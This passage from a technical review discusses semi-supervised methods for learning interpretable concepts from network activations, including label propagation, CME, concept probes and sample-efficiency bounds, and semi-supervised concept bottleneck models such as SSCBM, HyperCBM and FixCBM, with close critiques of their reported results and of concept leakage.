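A simpler version appears in *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions* by Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty. It keeps the labels fixed and sets each unlabelled example to the weighted average of its neighbours:

$$f_j=\frac{\sum_i w_{ij}f_i}{\sum_i w_{ij}} .$$

Take four photographs in a row, each connected only to the next with a weight of 1. The first has the label 0 and the last has the label 1. If the two in the middle have values $a$ and $b$, then

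$$a=\frac{0+b}{2},\qquad b=\frac{a+1}{2},$$

which gives $a=1/3$ and $b=2/3$. Repeated averaging leads to the same values. Starting from 0 and 0, the middle pair becomes (0, 0.5), (0.25, 0.5), (0.25, 0.625), (0.31, 0.625) and so on.

The same calculation works for graded labels. If the end photographs have measured stripe strengths of 0.2 and 0.8, the middle ones settle at 0.4 and 0.6. What the output means still depends on the labels. With yes-or-no labels, 1/3 is not an amount of stripe but the probability that someone who starts at that photograph and keeps moving to a random neighbour reaches the "yes" label before the "no" label.

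The weights also affect the values. If the connection between the two middle photographs has a weight of only 0.1, their values become 0.08 and 0.92. Most of the change then happens between them, which suits photographs that form two separate groups but would distort a concept that varies evenly across a range with few photographs.

Label spreading itself is less suitable for estimating amounts, because the values depend on $\alpha$. On the original chain, the share of the total score that goes to "yes" is 0.22 and 0.78 for the two middle photographs when $\alpha$ is 0.5, but 0.49 and 0.51 when $\alpha$ is 0.99. Both settings put the photographs in the right order, but when $\alpha$ is 0.99, even the labelled photographs at the ends have shares of 0.48 and 0.52.

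Neither version produces a concept vector, so an analyst who wants a sensitivity score has to fit a vector to the spread labels, for instance with the covariance formula of Pahde and colleagues. If the labels spread along the wrong connections, the error will carry over into the vector.

### When similar activations are no guide

How similar two activations are depends on everything the network encodes, not just the concept. Suppose stripes change a layer's activations by 1 unit and a bright background changes them by 5. A plain photograph with a bright background is then 1 unit from a striped one with a bright background and 5 units from a plain one with a dark background. If only the last two are labelled, the first gets the label "striped". More unlabelled photographs with bright backgrounds would only strengthen the wrong connection. Zhu and colleagues warn that the graph often doesn't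 reflect the intended classification. Farquhar and colleagues found a similar problem in probes trained without labels, which pick up whatever feature is most prominent.

A linear probe can easily detect some concepts that the graph barely reflects. For example, striped and plain photographs might differ by four standard deviations along one direction in a layer with 2,048 activations, with independent noise of the same size in every direction. The ideal linear probe would classify 97.7% of photographs correctly. But the average squared distance would be 4,096 between two striped photographs and 4,112 between a striped and a plain one, and a striped photograph would be closer to another striped one than to a plain one only about 54% of the time. Reducing the activations to a few informative dimensions first would help, but finding those dimensions may require labels.

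When very few examples are labelled, a random walk through a large graph may take so long to reach a label that its starting point hardly matters. Almost every unlabelled example then gets the same value, with sharp spikes around the labelled ones. Calder, Slepčev and Thorpe (2020), in *Rates of Convergence for Laplacian Semi-Supervised Learning with Low Labeling Rates*, study random points connected to others within a distance $\varepsilon$. They show that, as the number of points grows, the share of labelled points has to be much larger than $\varepsilon^2$ to avoid this. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ in a space about one unit across, that means well above 0.25%, although the result gives only an order of magnitude.

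*Poisson Learning* (2020) traces nearly all of the problem to a large constant added to every value, and proposes an algorithm that remains accurate at very low label rates. Zhu and colleagues use a simpler correction that rescales the values to match the known frequency of the concept. Suppose four photographs have values of 0.72, 0.72, 0.68 and 0.68. A threshold of 0.5 would label them all "striped". If half of all photographs are known to be striped, the correction moves the threshold to the average, 0.70, and separates the two pairs. The correction depends on knowing the frequency. Zhou and colleagues found that it worked very well with one label for each of four equally common classes, but worse with ten labels chosen at random, probably because those labels misrepresented the frequencies.

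### CME

Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2020), in *Now You See Me (CME)*, built label spreading into a method for explaining a whole network. CME, short for "concept-based model extraction", needs the network's training data and concept labels for a small part of it. It has three steps:

1. For every layer and every concept, train a separate predictor of the concept from that layer's activations. The predictor can learn from labelled and unlabelled examples together.
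2. For each concept, keep the predictor from the layer with the lowest error.
3. Use these predictors to label all the training data, and fit a decision tree or logistic regression that predicts the network's answer from the predicted concepts.

A concept such as shape needs only one predictor, which picks one of several mutually exclusive values. Different concepts can also come from different layers. The third step produces a readable approximation of the network, such as a decision tree that first checks whether the shape is a heart. Kazhdan and colleagues measure its fidelity, the share of test inputs for which it gives the same answer as the network. High fidelity would suggest that the concepts can account for the network's answers.

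They first tried CME on dSprites, a set of small black-and-white images that a program generated from every combination of shape, size, rotation and position. They kept 36,864 images, showing squares, ellipses and hearts in six sizes, eight rotations and 256 positions. One network learned to recognise the shape, and another learned to recognise all 18 combinations of shape and size. Both classified every test image correctly. CME received concept labels for 100 randomly chosen images, or 0.27% of those kept, and used label spreading.

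The comparison method was Net2Vec, which fits a logistic regression to one convolutional layer after averaging each feature over the image. The last column below shows what an approximation would score by always giving the same answer:

| Network's task | CME | Net2Vec | Constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 100.0% | 24.5% | 33.3% |
| Shape and size | 99.3% | 38.3% | 5.6% |
| Bird species | 74.4% | 73.8% | about 0.5% |

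Net2Vec's 24.5% for shape is below the 33.3% expected by chance, since the three shapes are equally common. The stated variation between runs, 3.6 percentage points, is too small to explain the gap. A method that lacked information about shape would still score about 33%, and a score well below that requires systematically wrong answers. Swapping Net2Vec's three answers in some fixed way would have raised its accuracy to at least 37.7%. The final step should have corrected such a mix-up, because it learns which network answer goes with each predicted shape. Net2Vec also did better on the harder task, which required both shape and size. The 24.5% therefore probably reflects a fault in the baseline or its scoring, and 33.3% is a better reference point for CME.

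CME's own result is still strong, but the task was easy for label spreading. A network that recognises shapes perfectly must separate the three shapes by its final layers, so the labels are mainly needed to name groups that already exist. The second network has 18 groups, and 100 random labels include at least one from each about 94% of the time.

The comparison also does not show how much the unlabelled images contributed. CME could use the fully connected layers near the output, where the second network represented the relevant concepts, while Net2Vec used only a convolutional layer. CME also kept information about position that Net2Vec averaged away. A fairer test would be to fit an ordinary logistic regression to the layers CME used, with the same 100 labels, but Kazhdan and colleagues do not report one.

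### The same method on bird photographs

The third row of the table comes from Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), which Koh, Bai, and Crabbé and van der Schaar also used in their experiments. It contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with yes-or-no labels for 312 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Kazhdan and colleagues used the reduced set of 112 attributes that Koh and colleagues prepared. Their network, an Inception v3, identified the species correctly in 82.7% of test photographs.

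Here they replaced label spreading with logistic regression, which they report performed better. Logistic regression ignores unlabelled photographs, so CME's concept predictors learned only from the labelled ones. The unlabelled photographs were used only in the final step, which combined the predicted concepts with the network's answers. CME scored 0.6 percentage points higher than Net2Vec, but results varied by about 3 points between runs. The F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were also almost equal, at 86.3% and 85.9%. The results on the more realistic dataset therefore show no sign of a gain from spreading labels, and the choice of logistic regression suggests that spreading them made the predictions worse.

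The experiment also used more than a few labels. Fifteen labelled photographs per species make 3,000, a quarter of the collection. Koh and colleagues had given all birds of a species the same concept labels, and the training photographs already had species labels. One photograph per species with concept labels would therefore have been enough to fill in the rest, without a graph or activations. This makes CUB in this form a poor test of learning from partly labelled data.

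The shared labels affect another of CME's results. When Kazhdan and colleagues gave the final step the true values of the 32 most important attributes, it identified over 96% of the birds correctly. They take this as evidence that the network's accuracy would improve by up to 14 percentage points if it learned these attributes. But attributes that are constant within a species nearly identify the species when combined, so they would give high accuracy even if a photograph didn't show them.

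Although the predicted attributes were usually right, a quarter of the test photographs had at least four wrong ones. A bottleneck model trained on the concept labels reached an F1 score of 92%, but it agreed with the original network on only 77.5% of photographs. Kazhdan and colleagues conclude that the network also relies on information outside the 112 attributes. That is plausible, but errors in predicting the attributes would also lower the agreement.

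### Is the concept missing, or are there too few labels?

When a classifier trained on a layer's activations does badly with 100 labels, it may need more labels, or the layer may not represent the concept. These explanations lead to opposite conclusions about the network, and a single accuracy figure isn't enough to tell which is right.

CME predicted shape well from the shape network's activations but predicted size, rotation and position badly, which Kazhdan and colleagues interpret as the network not having learned them. Some of the low accuracy could also come from having so few examples per value, since 100 random labels provide about 33 examples of each shape, 17 of each size, 12 of each rotation and only six of each horizontal position. These two explanations are hard to separate, but size provides the best evidence for the first. With the same number of labels and the same six values,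 CME predicted size well in the second network, which needed it, and badly in the shape network.

In a follow-up, *Is Disentanglement all you need?*, Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2021) varied how much the network's task depended on the concepts. One network had to name the shape, another only had to recognise hearts, and a third had to answer "yes" when an image showed either a heart or a large shape but not both. Concept accuracy fell as the task depended less on the concepts. Each test used 500 concept labels, so the difference must come from the networks. But a network that only recognises hearts might still weakly encode the difference between squares and ellipses, in a form that takes 5,000 labels to find.

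Plotting accuracy against the number of labels would help to settle this. In the earlier example with 2,048 activations, subtracting the average of the plain photographs from that of the striped ones gives a vector that classifies photographs correctly about 61% of the time with 10 labels, 79% with 100 and 95% with 1,000, close to the limit of 97.7%. Another concept might also start at 61% but stay there however many labels the analyst added. Accuracy with 10 labels would not distinguish that concept from the first, which the layer encodes almost perfectly.

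If a probe's accuracy is still rising as labels are added, there are too few labels to draw a conclusion. If it levels off near chance, more labels of the same kind are unlikely to help that probe. Kazhdan and colleagues plotted accuracy against the number of labels for other methods in 2021, and found that concept bottleneck models needed labels for almost 40% of the training images to exceed 60% average accuracy. They left out CME because its results depend so heavily on the network's task, so the curve that would show whether more labels help CME is missing.

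*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) describes a suitable procedure for text. The same probe is trained with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 64 and 256 labelled documents per class, while the representation and test set stay fixed. Every method gets the same labelled documents, and the experiment is repeated five times with different selections, because an unlucky choice of four documents can lower accuracy by more than the difference between two methods.

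Some curves flatten early, as in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), where a detector of toxic text kept about 99% of its performance when the researchers used only 10% of the labelled data to find the relevant features. Including a concept that the activations certainly contain also helps, because if a probe fails on that concept, its other failures cannot be interpreted until it is fixed. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides such concepts in artificial activations built from known features. Linear probes trained on a sample of two million of these activations reached an average F1 score of 0.974, so a curve that flattened at 0.6 on the same data would point to a faulty probe.

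### What unlabelled activations have added elsewhere

Two curves on the same plot can also show how many labels the unlabelled data replace. If a method reaches 80% accuracy with 50 labels and an ordinary probe needs 200, the unlabelled examples have replaced 150 labels. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a large comparison of this kind on language models. They used features that a sparse autoencoder had learned from unlabelled activations, rather than spreading labels through a graph. For each concept, they selected the 16 or 128 features that differed most between labelled positive and negative texts, and fitted a logistic regression to those.

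They used 113 datasets and between 2 and 1,024 labelled examples. For each number of labels, they used validation data to choose the best probe, first from five ordinary methods and then from those five plus the autoencoder probes. Adding the autoencoder probes did not improve average performance at any number of labels. The autoencoder probes did better on some datasets, but not consistently enough to be worth adding. This is stronger evidence than CME's because the baselines were good and the number of labels varied, though it covers only one way of using unlabelled activations.

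Results for graphs are more encouraging with image-text models. *Efficient and Context-Aware Label Propagation for Zero-/Few-Shot Training-Free Adaptation of Vision-Language Model* (2024) cites recent studies in which label propagation helped these models with new classification tasks. The studies pass labels from text descriptions of the classes to the test images. Similarity is probably more meaningful in these models' embeddings than in the middle layers of an ordinary classifier, because the models learn by matching images to texts.

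A linear probe can also label data without a graph. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) uses probes on a language model's activations to extend people's preference labels to more data, then trains the model on the larger labelled set. This method is useful for improving a model but unsuitable for studying a frozen one, because the training changes the activations.

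### Labels that are missing for a reason

In CME's experiments on dSprites, the labelled images were a random sample. In practice, people often label the cases that interest them or seem clear. Suppose 300 of 1,000 photographs are striped, and annotators label half of the striped ones but only a tenth of the plain ones. This gives 150 "yes" labels and 70 "no" labels, so 68% of the labels are "yes", although only 30% of the photographs are striped. Correcting the spread values to match the labels' frequencies would then make the result worse.

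If the annotators skipped photographs because they were blurred, the labels among sharp photographs are still representative. But the graph may be wrong when it extends those labels to blurred photographs, because nobody has checked whether the same connections hold there. Labels that are missing because of the concept itself are harder to deal with. Even among photographs with identical activations, 30% of which are striped, 68% of the labels would be "yes". Adding more unlabelled photographs can't help anyone detect the difference, because they contain no information about why nobody labelled them.

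If the labelling rates are known, the analyst can correct the bias by weighting the labels. Counting each "yes" twice and each "no" ten times restores the totals of 300 and 700. If the rates are unknown, the analyst can label every photograph in a small random sample, including the unclear ones. With graded labels, annotators may skip the intermediate cases. Averaging along the graph will then fill in the middle of the scale from its two ends, as in the chain of four, with no labels there to check the values against.

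Kazhdan and colleagues suggest that future work could choose the most informative examples to label. This could reduce the number of labels needed, but the labelled examples would no longer be representative, so the test examples should still come from a random sample.

### When unlabelled data can identify a concept at all

Even unlimited unlabelled data may not identify the direction that encodes a concept. Suppose a layer has two independent Gaussian activations with the same spread, one of which encodes stripes. Plotted against each other, they form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation, so finding the stripes axis requires labels.

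Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025) prove in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* that class labels such as "shark" and "turtle" can take the place of concept labels if the classes differ in the right ways. In their example, sharks are sleek ocean predators, and turtles live in the ocean and have shells. Comparing the two classes separates "predator" and "sleek body", which only sharks have, from "ocean" and "shell". It doesn't separate "predator" from "sleek body", because sharks have both.

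Identifying every class-related concept separately requires more varied classes. For each concept, there must be a class that has it and other classes that lack it but together cover all the remaining concepts. For "predator", the classes that lack it could be turtles and a sleek plant-eating fish. The condition fails for dog breeds that differ only in combinations of shared features such as "barks" and "furry", if no feature sets one breed apart. The proof also assumes a model that reproduces the data distribution exactly, so it shows what is possible in principle but doesn't guarantee that an ordinary classifier's activations separate the concepts.

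Even when the conditions hold, the method recovers each concept only up to an unknown invertible transformation, and in no particular order. For example, one recovered variable may order photographs by how striped they are, but it may run from most to least striped, and its steps may have any size. A few labels are needed to determine which concept each variable represents, as well as its direction and scale.

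Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, calculate how many labels this takes. For each concept, they fit a regression on all the recovered variables with a penalty that favours using only one, and then find the best one-to-one matching between variables and concepts. In the simplest case, where each concept is a rescaled variable plus noise, a sufficient number of labels is

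$$n\ge\frac{64\,c^2s^2}{E^2}\left(1+\sqrt{8\log\frac{d}{\delta}}+8\log\frac{d}{\delta}\right).$$

Here $d$ is the number of variables, $s$ the standard deviation of the noise, $E$ the largest acceptable error in the weights, and $\delta$ the acceptable probability of a wrong matching. The constant $c$ grows with the correlation between variables. Halving the acceptable error requires four times as many labels. But with $\delta=0.05$, going from 10 variables to 100 requires about 40% more labels, because $d$ appears only in the logarithm.

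The guarantee requires correlations below 1/14, or about 0.07, which would exclude many pairs of everyday concepts, such as neckties and moustaches. In simulations, the method continued to work with much higher correlations. Fokkema and colleagues also tested it on rendered images of objects that varied in position, rotation, colour and lighting. The following results use variables from iVAE, an existing method for recovering the factors behind a set of images:

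| Labelled images | Variables matched wrongly | $R^2$, linear | $R^2$, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| 20 | 24% | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0% | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0.48 | 0.74 |

A hundred labels were enough to match every variable to its concept, but not to predict the concepts' values well. The linear probe barely improves after 1,000 labels, so a shortage of labels no longer explains its errors. The variables do contain more information about the concepts, since a neural network predicts the values much better from them. Part of the gap may arise because several concepts are angles, and a straight line can't follow a full circle. An analyst whose linear probe stops improving should therefore try a more flexible probe, and run the same probe on an untrained network, before concluding that a layer lacks the concept.

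## Training concept bottleneck models with partly labelled data

A probe can't find a concept that a layer doesn't encode, however many labels are available, but training the network to predict the concept can make the layer encode it. A concept bottleneck model is trained this way, so unlabelled images can change its activations. In an earlier example, labels for "striped" spread between photographs with similar backgrounds, because the background affected the activations more than the stripes did. Training could increase the effect of stripes and reduce that of the background until two photographs with similar activations were usually both striped or both unstriped.

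The drawback is that a bottleneck model doesn't explain the original network. Suppose a hospital already uses a classifier for knee x-rays, and somebody trains a bottleneck model on the same images. Even if the new model detects bone spurs and bases its predictions on them, that isn't evidence that the old classifier does.

### SSCBM

In *Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) train a network called SSCBM on images that all have class labels, such as the species of a bird. Only some of the images also have concept labels.

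SSCBM builds on the concept embedding model (CEM), which represents each concept by a vector as well as a score. From each image, a CEM computes two vectors for concept $i$, $c_i^+$ for "present" and $c_i^-$ for "absent", and uses the pair to predict the probability $p_i$ that the concept is present. It then passes a mixture to the part of the network that predicts the class:

$$\hat c_i=p_i\,c_i^{+}+(1-p_i)\,c_i^{-}.$$

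If $p_i=0.9$ and the two vectors are (2, 1) and (0, 3), the mixture is (1.8, 1.2). Another image may have the same probability but different vectors, so the class predictor can receive different information about two images with identical concept probabilities.

For labelled images, an ordinary classification loss compares $p_i$ with the concept label. For unlabelled images, SSCBM computes two substitutes for the missing label:

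1. **A label from similar images.** An image encoder finds the nearest labelled images by cosine distance, and SSCBM averages their labels, weighting each by the inverse of its distance. If three neighbours at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 have the labels 1, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14, and the pseudo-label is 0.86.
2. **A label from a heatmap.** SSCBM computes the cosine between the concept's vector and the image features at each position, which gives a map of where the image resembles the concept. It averages the map and applies a threshold to get a yes or no.

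An alignment loss penalises differences between the two. Hu and colleagues added it because a CEM trained only on the neighbours' labels often based its concept predictions on irrelevant parts of the image. The total loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\lambda_1\mathcal L_{\text{concept}}+\lambda_2\mathcal L_{\text{align}},$$

where the task loss covers every image, with or without concept labels.

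Averaging the heatmap discards location. A map with 0.3 everywhere has the same average as one with 0.9 on a third of the image and 0 elsewhere, so the alignment loss doesn't directly reward a network for using the wing to detect "brown wing". If one takes the formula literally, the threshold also leaves the loss with no slope to train on, because a tiny change in the heatmap almost never changes a yes to a no. Hu and colleagues presumably use the average itself, or a smooth approximation, during training.

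### Results on bird photographs

On the CUB bird photographs, Hu and colleagues gave SSCBM concept labels for up to 20% of the training images, or five per species. The table shows the results at 20%, with a fully labelled CEM for comparison:

| Model | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CEM, all concept labels | 96.39% | 79.82% |
| SSCBM | 92.09% | 70.07% |
| CEM with neighbours' labels | 86.83% | 67.64% |
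| Ordinary bottleneck with neighbours' labels | 86.67% | 16.43% |
| Label-free bottleneck | not measured | 74.31% |

A 2024 preprint had reported higher accuracy for SSCBM with 20% of the labels, at 93.19% for concepts and 75.51% for species. In the published figures, SSCBM trails the fully labelled model by 9.8 percentage points in species accuracy, compared with 4.3 in the preprint.

SSCBM predicted concepts better than the other two models trained with partial labels. But the label-free model, which takes its concepts from a language model and needs no concept labels, identified species more accurately however much of the data was labelled. Its concepts differ from those in the bird annotations, so the annotations can't be used to score them.

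Hu and colleagues also removed each substitute label in turn. Without the neighbours' labels, SSCBM's accuracy was 91.94% on concepts and 68.99% on species, and with 10% of the labels it predicted concepts slightly more accurately than the full model did. The neighbours' labels contributed little, although Hu and colleagues call their removal a significant loss.

Without the heatmap labels, concept accuracy was between 80.6% and 80.9% whether there was one labelled photograph per species or five, which suggests that the model gave nearly the same answers for every image. A very similar model, the CEM trained on neighbours' labels, reached 86.83%. The training of the version without heatmap labels therefore probably went wrong, and the heatmaps may add much less than the 11-point difference in the comparison.

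The 81% is still useful as a rough estimate of the accuracy of always guessing each concept's more common value, a baseline that Hu and colleagues' comparison lacks. If the estimate is right, SSCBM avoided about 58% of the errors from constant guessing and the CEM trained on fully labelled data avoided about 81%, a much larger difference than that between their accuracies of 92% and 96%.

### When the species determines the concepts

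The bird results depend heavily on whether Hu and colleagues used the labels of Koh and colleagues, which give every photograph of a species the same concepts. These labels cover the 112 concepts that a majority vote assigned to at least ten species. Hu and colleagues almost certainly used them for SSCBM, because they follow the settings of the original bottleneck model and the CEM, and *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) lists the work behind both among the studies that use this vote.

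If so, SSCBM did not need to search for similar images. The known species and one labelled photograph of each would have been enough to fill in the missing labels, as in CME's experiment on these photographs.

The same shortcut works on new photographs. With one labelled photograph per species, SSCBM identified 66.72% of the test birds and got 88.99% of the concepts right. If one ignored its concept predictions and instead looked up the concepts of the species it predicted, all the concepts would be right for the 66.72%. For the other birds, the predicted species would usually be similar to the true one. If the two shared 80% of their concept values, the overall concept accuracy would be 0.667 + 0.333 × 0.80 = 93.3%.

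This lookup would beat SSCBM as long as the species mistaken for each other shared more than 67% of their concept values. If 19% of the labels are "yes", as the estimate above implies, even two species picked at random share at least 69% on average. The lookup would therefore very probably have predicted the concepts better than SSCBM, without examining the image for any of the concepts.

In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that the species-wide labels agree with the original annotations of individual photographs on only about 82% of image-concept pairs. Keeping only the annotations that people marked as definite raises agreement to about 84%, so annotators' uncertainty accounts for little of the disagreement.

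Some disagreements between the labels for a photograph and those for its species are mistakes by annotators, since only one person, who was not a bird expert, labelled each photograph. Others arise because the photograph doesn't show the feature, for instance when a bird's legs are out of sight but its species has the label "grey legs". The vote also removes real differences between males and females. A model that judged each photograph correctly would therefore be marked wrong whenever the species label didn't match the photograph. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a model can score well above 82% on these labels only by inferring what is typical of the species.

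A fairer test would use concept labels for each individual image and hide the class labels of the unlabelled images. Hu and colleagues' skin-lesion dataset meets the first condition, because lesions with the same diagnosis can differ on the clinical checklist that supplies the concepts. With 20% of the labels, SSCBM predicted 76.52% of these concepts correctly, compared with 73.04% for the CEM with neighbours' labels and 77.15% for the fully labelled CEM.

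### A hypergraph for medical images

Medical images are a better test for the same reason, and concept labels for them are expensive. Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) adapted SSCBM to medical images in *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model*. They argue that the neighbours SSCBM finds for medical images are unreliable because it compares images using features learned from everyday photographs.

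The HyperCBM model uses hypergraphs, in which one connection can join any number of items instead of just two. One of its hypergraphs connects concepts. For each image, the model groups every concept with those whose vectors are most similar, gives some groups more weight than others, and updates each concept's vector using the groups it belongs to. The model can then use one concept to help predict others that occur with it.

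The other hypergraph joins positions within an image that have similar features, and smooths the features within each group. HyperCBM selects the nearest labelled images before this smoothing. It then uses the smoothed features to measure the distance to each and, like SSCBM, averages their labels with more weight on the closer ones. It updates the encoder used for this search after every pass through the training data, so the neighbours can change as the network learns from ultrasound or skin images.

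Yang and colleagues tested HyperCBM on 671 ultrasound scans for placenta accreta (when the placenta grows too deeply into the womb), 254 breast ultrasound scans and 3,205 skin images. In each cell below, the first number is for SSCBM and the second is for HyperCBM. The ranking column gives the concept AUC, which is the chance that an image with a concept scores higher than one without it, so 50% is no better than guessing.

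| Images | Concept labels | Concept accuracy | Concept ranking | Diagnosis accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placenta | 10% | 73.8 / 81.6 | 56.3 / 64.4 | 73.8 / 76.9 |
| Placenta | 40% | 78.2 / 84.1 | 60.5 / 68.7 | 76.4 / 78.7 |
| Breast | 10% | 71.4 / 72.5 | 52.9 / 56.7 | 61.6 / 65.5 |
| Breast | 40% | 73.9 / 76.3 | 56.2 / 61.9 | 72.9 / 75.3 |
| Skin | 10% | 88.0 / 88.3 | 53.1 / 54.6 | 73.9 / 74.0 |
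| Skin | 40% | 88.8 / 89.9 | 56.5 / 60.1 | 74.9 / 75.9 |

The gain in concept accuracy on placenta scans is much larger than the variation between runs. The other gains are less certain. The breast test set has only about 51 images, so a lead of four percentage points in diagnosis amounts to two patients. SSCBM was also a weak baseline on the placenta scans, where an ordinary bottleneck model predicted 77.5% of the concepts correctly with 10% of the labels.

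Concept accuracy on the skin images needs a baseline because most skin concepts are rare. HyperCBM got 88.3% of the concept labels right, but it ranked an image with a concept above one without it only 54.6% of the time. If a concept is present in a tenth of the images, a model that always predicts "no" is right 90% of the time and has a ranking score of 50%. Even with all the concept labels, HyperCBM's ranking score was only 62.3%. The ranking scores may be low partly because the concept scores were rounded to yes or no before ranking. Either way, these figures give a doctor little reason to trust the model when it predicts that a rare sign is present.

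Yang and colleagues also tested the two hypergraphs separately, using 10% of the labels. On placenta scans, concept accuracy was 73.6% with neither, 80.4% with the concept groups alone, 80.6% with the image groups alone and 81.6% with both. Either hypergraph alone gave most of the gain. On breast scans, diagnosis accuracy was 65.5% with both hypergraphs and with neither.

### Wrong labels that reinforce themselves

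Yang and colleagues name noisy pseudo-labels as a limitation of HyperCBM, especially when the unlabelled images come from a different source. Such errors can grow if the network being trained also produces the labels. Suppose it gives a plain shirt with sharp folds a score of 0.6 for "striped". If the score is rounded to a "yes", training on that label raises the scores of this shirt and similar ones, perhaps to 0.9, and further training on the wrong labels reinforces the error. SSCBM finds neighbours with a fixed encoder, so training neither corrects nor reinforces a wrong neighbour. HyperCBM updates its encoder during training, which can improve the choice of neighbours but can also make it reflect earlier mistakes.

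FixCBM, which *Concept-Consistent Semi-Supervised Learning for Concept Bottleneck Models via Confidence-Guided Pseudo-Label Propagation* (2026) introduces, uses the network's own predictions but filters them. It makes two copies of each unlabelled image. One is only flipped or cropped, and the network's concept scores $q_i$ for this copy provide the pseudo-labels. The other is heavily distorted, and the network learns to give it the same labels. The loss includes a concept only if

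$$\max(q_i,\,1-q_i)\ge 0.876 .$$

A score of 0.95 thus becomes "yes", 0.08 becomes "no", and 0.60 gets no label. The weight of this loss rises from zero to its full value over the first ten passes through the data, because early predictions are the least reliable. *Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models* by Bae, Shin and Lee, which has the same title as the SSCBM paper, also proposes a way to limit the effect of wrong pseudo-labels and reports a substantial saving in labelling costs.

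The FixCBM experiments on bird photographs with 10% of the concept labels tested each safeguard:

| Version | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full FixCBM | 91.57% | 75.92% |
| Keeping all pseudo-labels | 90.32% | 72.51% |
| No gradual start | 90.62% | 71.57% |
| No heavy distortion | 90.62% | 70.87% |
| No pseudo-labels | 90.65% | 69.38% |
| SSCBM, trained again for comparison | 90.05% | 66.78% |

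Concept accuracy was slightly lower with unfiltered pseudo-labels than with no pseudo-labels, which fits the idea that wrong labels do harm. With all the safeguards, pseudo-labels raised concept accuracy by only 0.9 points but species accuracy by 6.5 points.

The version without pseudo-labels also did slightly better than SSCBM on both measures. The paper says this version learns only from the labelled images, but the paper's formulas still apply the species loss to every image. The loss must have been applied to every image, because three photographs per species could hardly have given a species accuracy of 69.38% when a CEM with all the concept labels reached 69.00% in the same experiments. Species labels and a few concept labels therefore seem to be enough to achieve most of SSCBM's performance on birds without pseudo-labels.

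Differences of less than a point are hard to interpret, because SSCBM did better in these experiments with 5% of the labels than with 10%, and the fully labelled CEM's species accuracy was 11 points lower than Hu and colleagues reported. On skin lesions, the fully labelled CEM got 55.5% of the concepts right, compared with 77.2% in Hu and colleagues' experiments, so the claim that FixCBM can do better than full labelling depends on which CEM result is used as the baseline.

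The share of pseudo-labels that passed the filter rose during training to between 70% and 75%. The paper takes this as a sign that their quality improved, but a network also becomes more confident when it reinforces its own mistakes. The experiment hid existing concept labels for the bird photographs, and comparing the pseudo-labels with these would have measured pseudo-label quality directly.

Rare concepts are a particular problem for the filter. If a concept is present in 5% of images and the network gives every image a score of 0.05, its confidence in "no" is 0.95. All these "no" labels pass the filter, including the wrong ones, and training on them reinforces the network's tendency to answer "no". Separate thresholds for "yes" and "no" wouldn't correct these errors by themselves, but the analyst could also limit how many "no" labels each concept contributes.

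### Leakage

Leakage means that a model's concept scores or vectors carry information about the answer beyond what the concepts mean. The final answer may then depend on this extra information, even when the concept scores are accurate. Suppose a model has one concept, "striped", and gives zebras a score of 0.9 and tigers 0.8. The class predictor can separate the two animals perfectly by their scores, although both are striped.

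In a CEM, the vectors provide another route, and Hu and colleagues' results suggest that the network uses it. With 20% of the labels, the ordinary bottleneck and the CEM trained on neighbours' labels predicted concepts almost equally well (86.67% and 86.83%). Yet the ordinary bottleneck, which passes on only the scores, identified 16.43% of the birds, while the CEM identified 67.64%. Some of the difference may come from how well each model trained, but the concepts alone can hardly account for 51 points. SSCBM passes on the same kind of vectors, and most of its training images have a species label but no concept label, which encourages the vectors to encode the species.

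Saralajew and colleagues tested this by trying to reconstruct the models' answers from their concept scores. They couldn't do so for CEMs, and found the missing information in the vectors. They also estimated how accurate a model could be using only the concepts, by training classifiers on people's concept annotations for each photograph. The best classifier identified only 37.5% of the birds, about half of what bottleneck models commonly achieve. This isn't a strict limit, because the annotations contain errors and a network can detect how red a wing is, while an annotation records only whether it is red.

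One proposed remedy is to round the scores before the class predictor uses them. In the example, both animals would then get a 1 and become indistinguishable. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) cites Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) for the claim that rounded scores leak more than unrounded ones, whereas Saralajew and colleagues cite the same work for the opposite claim. The survey's claim can't be right for a given network, because rounding can remove information but can't add any. However, rounding doesn't remove all leakage. With species-wide labels, every species has its own combination of 112 yes-or-no values, so perfectly rounded scores still identify the bird.

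Other remedies for leakage add a separate path for the extra information. Sinha and Zhang describe models with additional, unnamed concepts and models with a side channel that runs directly from the image to the answer. The named concepts are then less likely to carry extra information, but they no longer explain the whole answer. Another approach first separates the image into independent factors and then matches concepts to them. In their comparison, Sinha and Zhang count two models of this last kind as protected against leakage, but not the model with unnamed concepts.

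Saralajew and colleagues instead limited what each concept score can depend on by replacing a ResNet50, whose features can draw on the whole photograph, with a network that computes each feature from a small patch. The share of birds that a probe could identify from the concept scores fell from 72% to 43%, close to the 37.5% identifiable from the human annotations. Training the concepts and the species together raised this share again and made the concept predictions less accurate. A user who wants every answer to follow from the named concepts therefore has to accept a much less accurate model, at least with these 112 concepts. They don't object to all leakage, since a model with an incomplete list of concepts may need some extra information to give useful answers.

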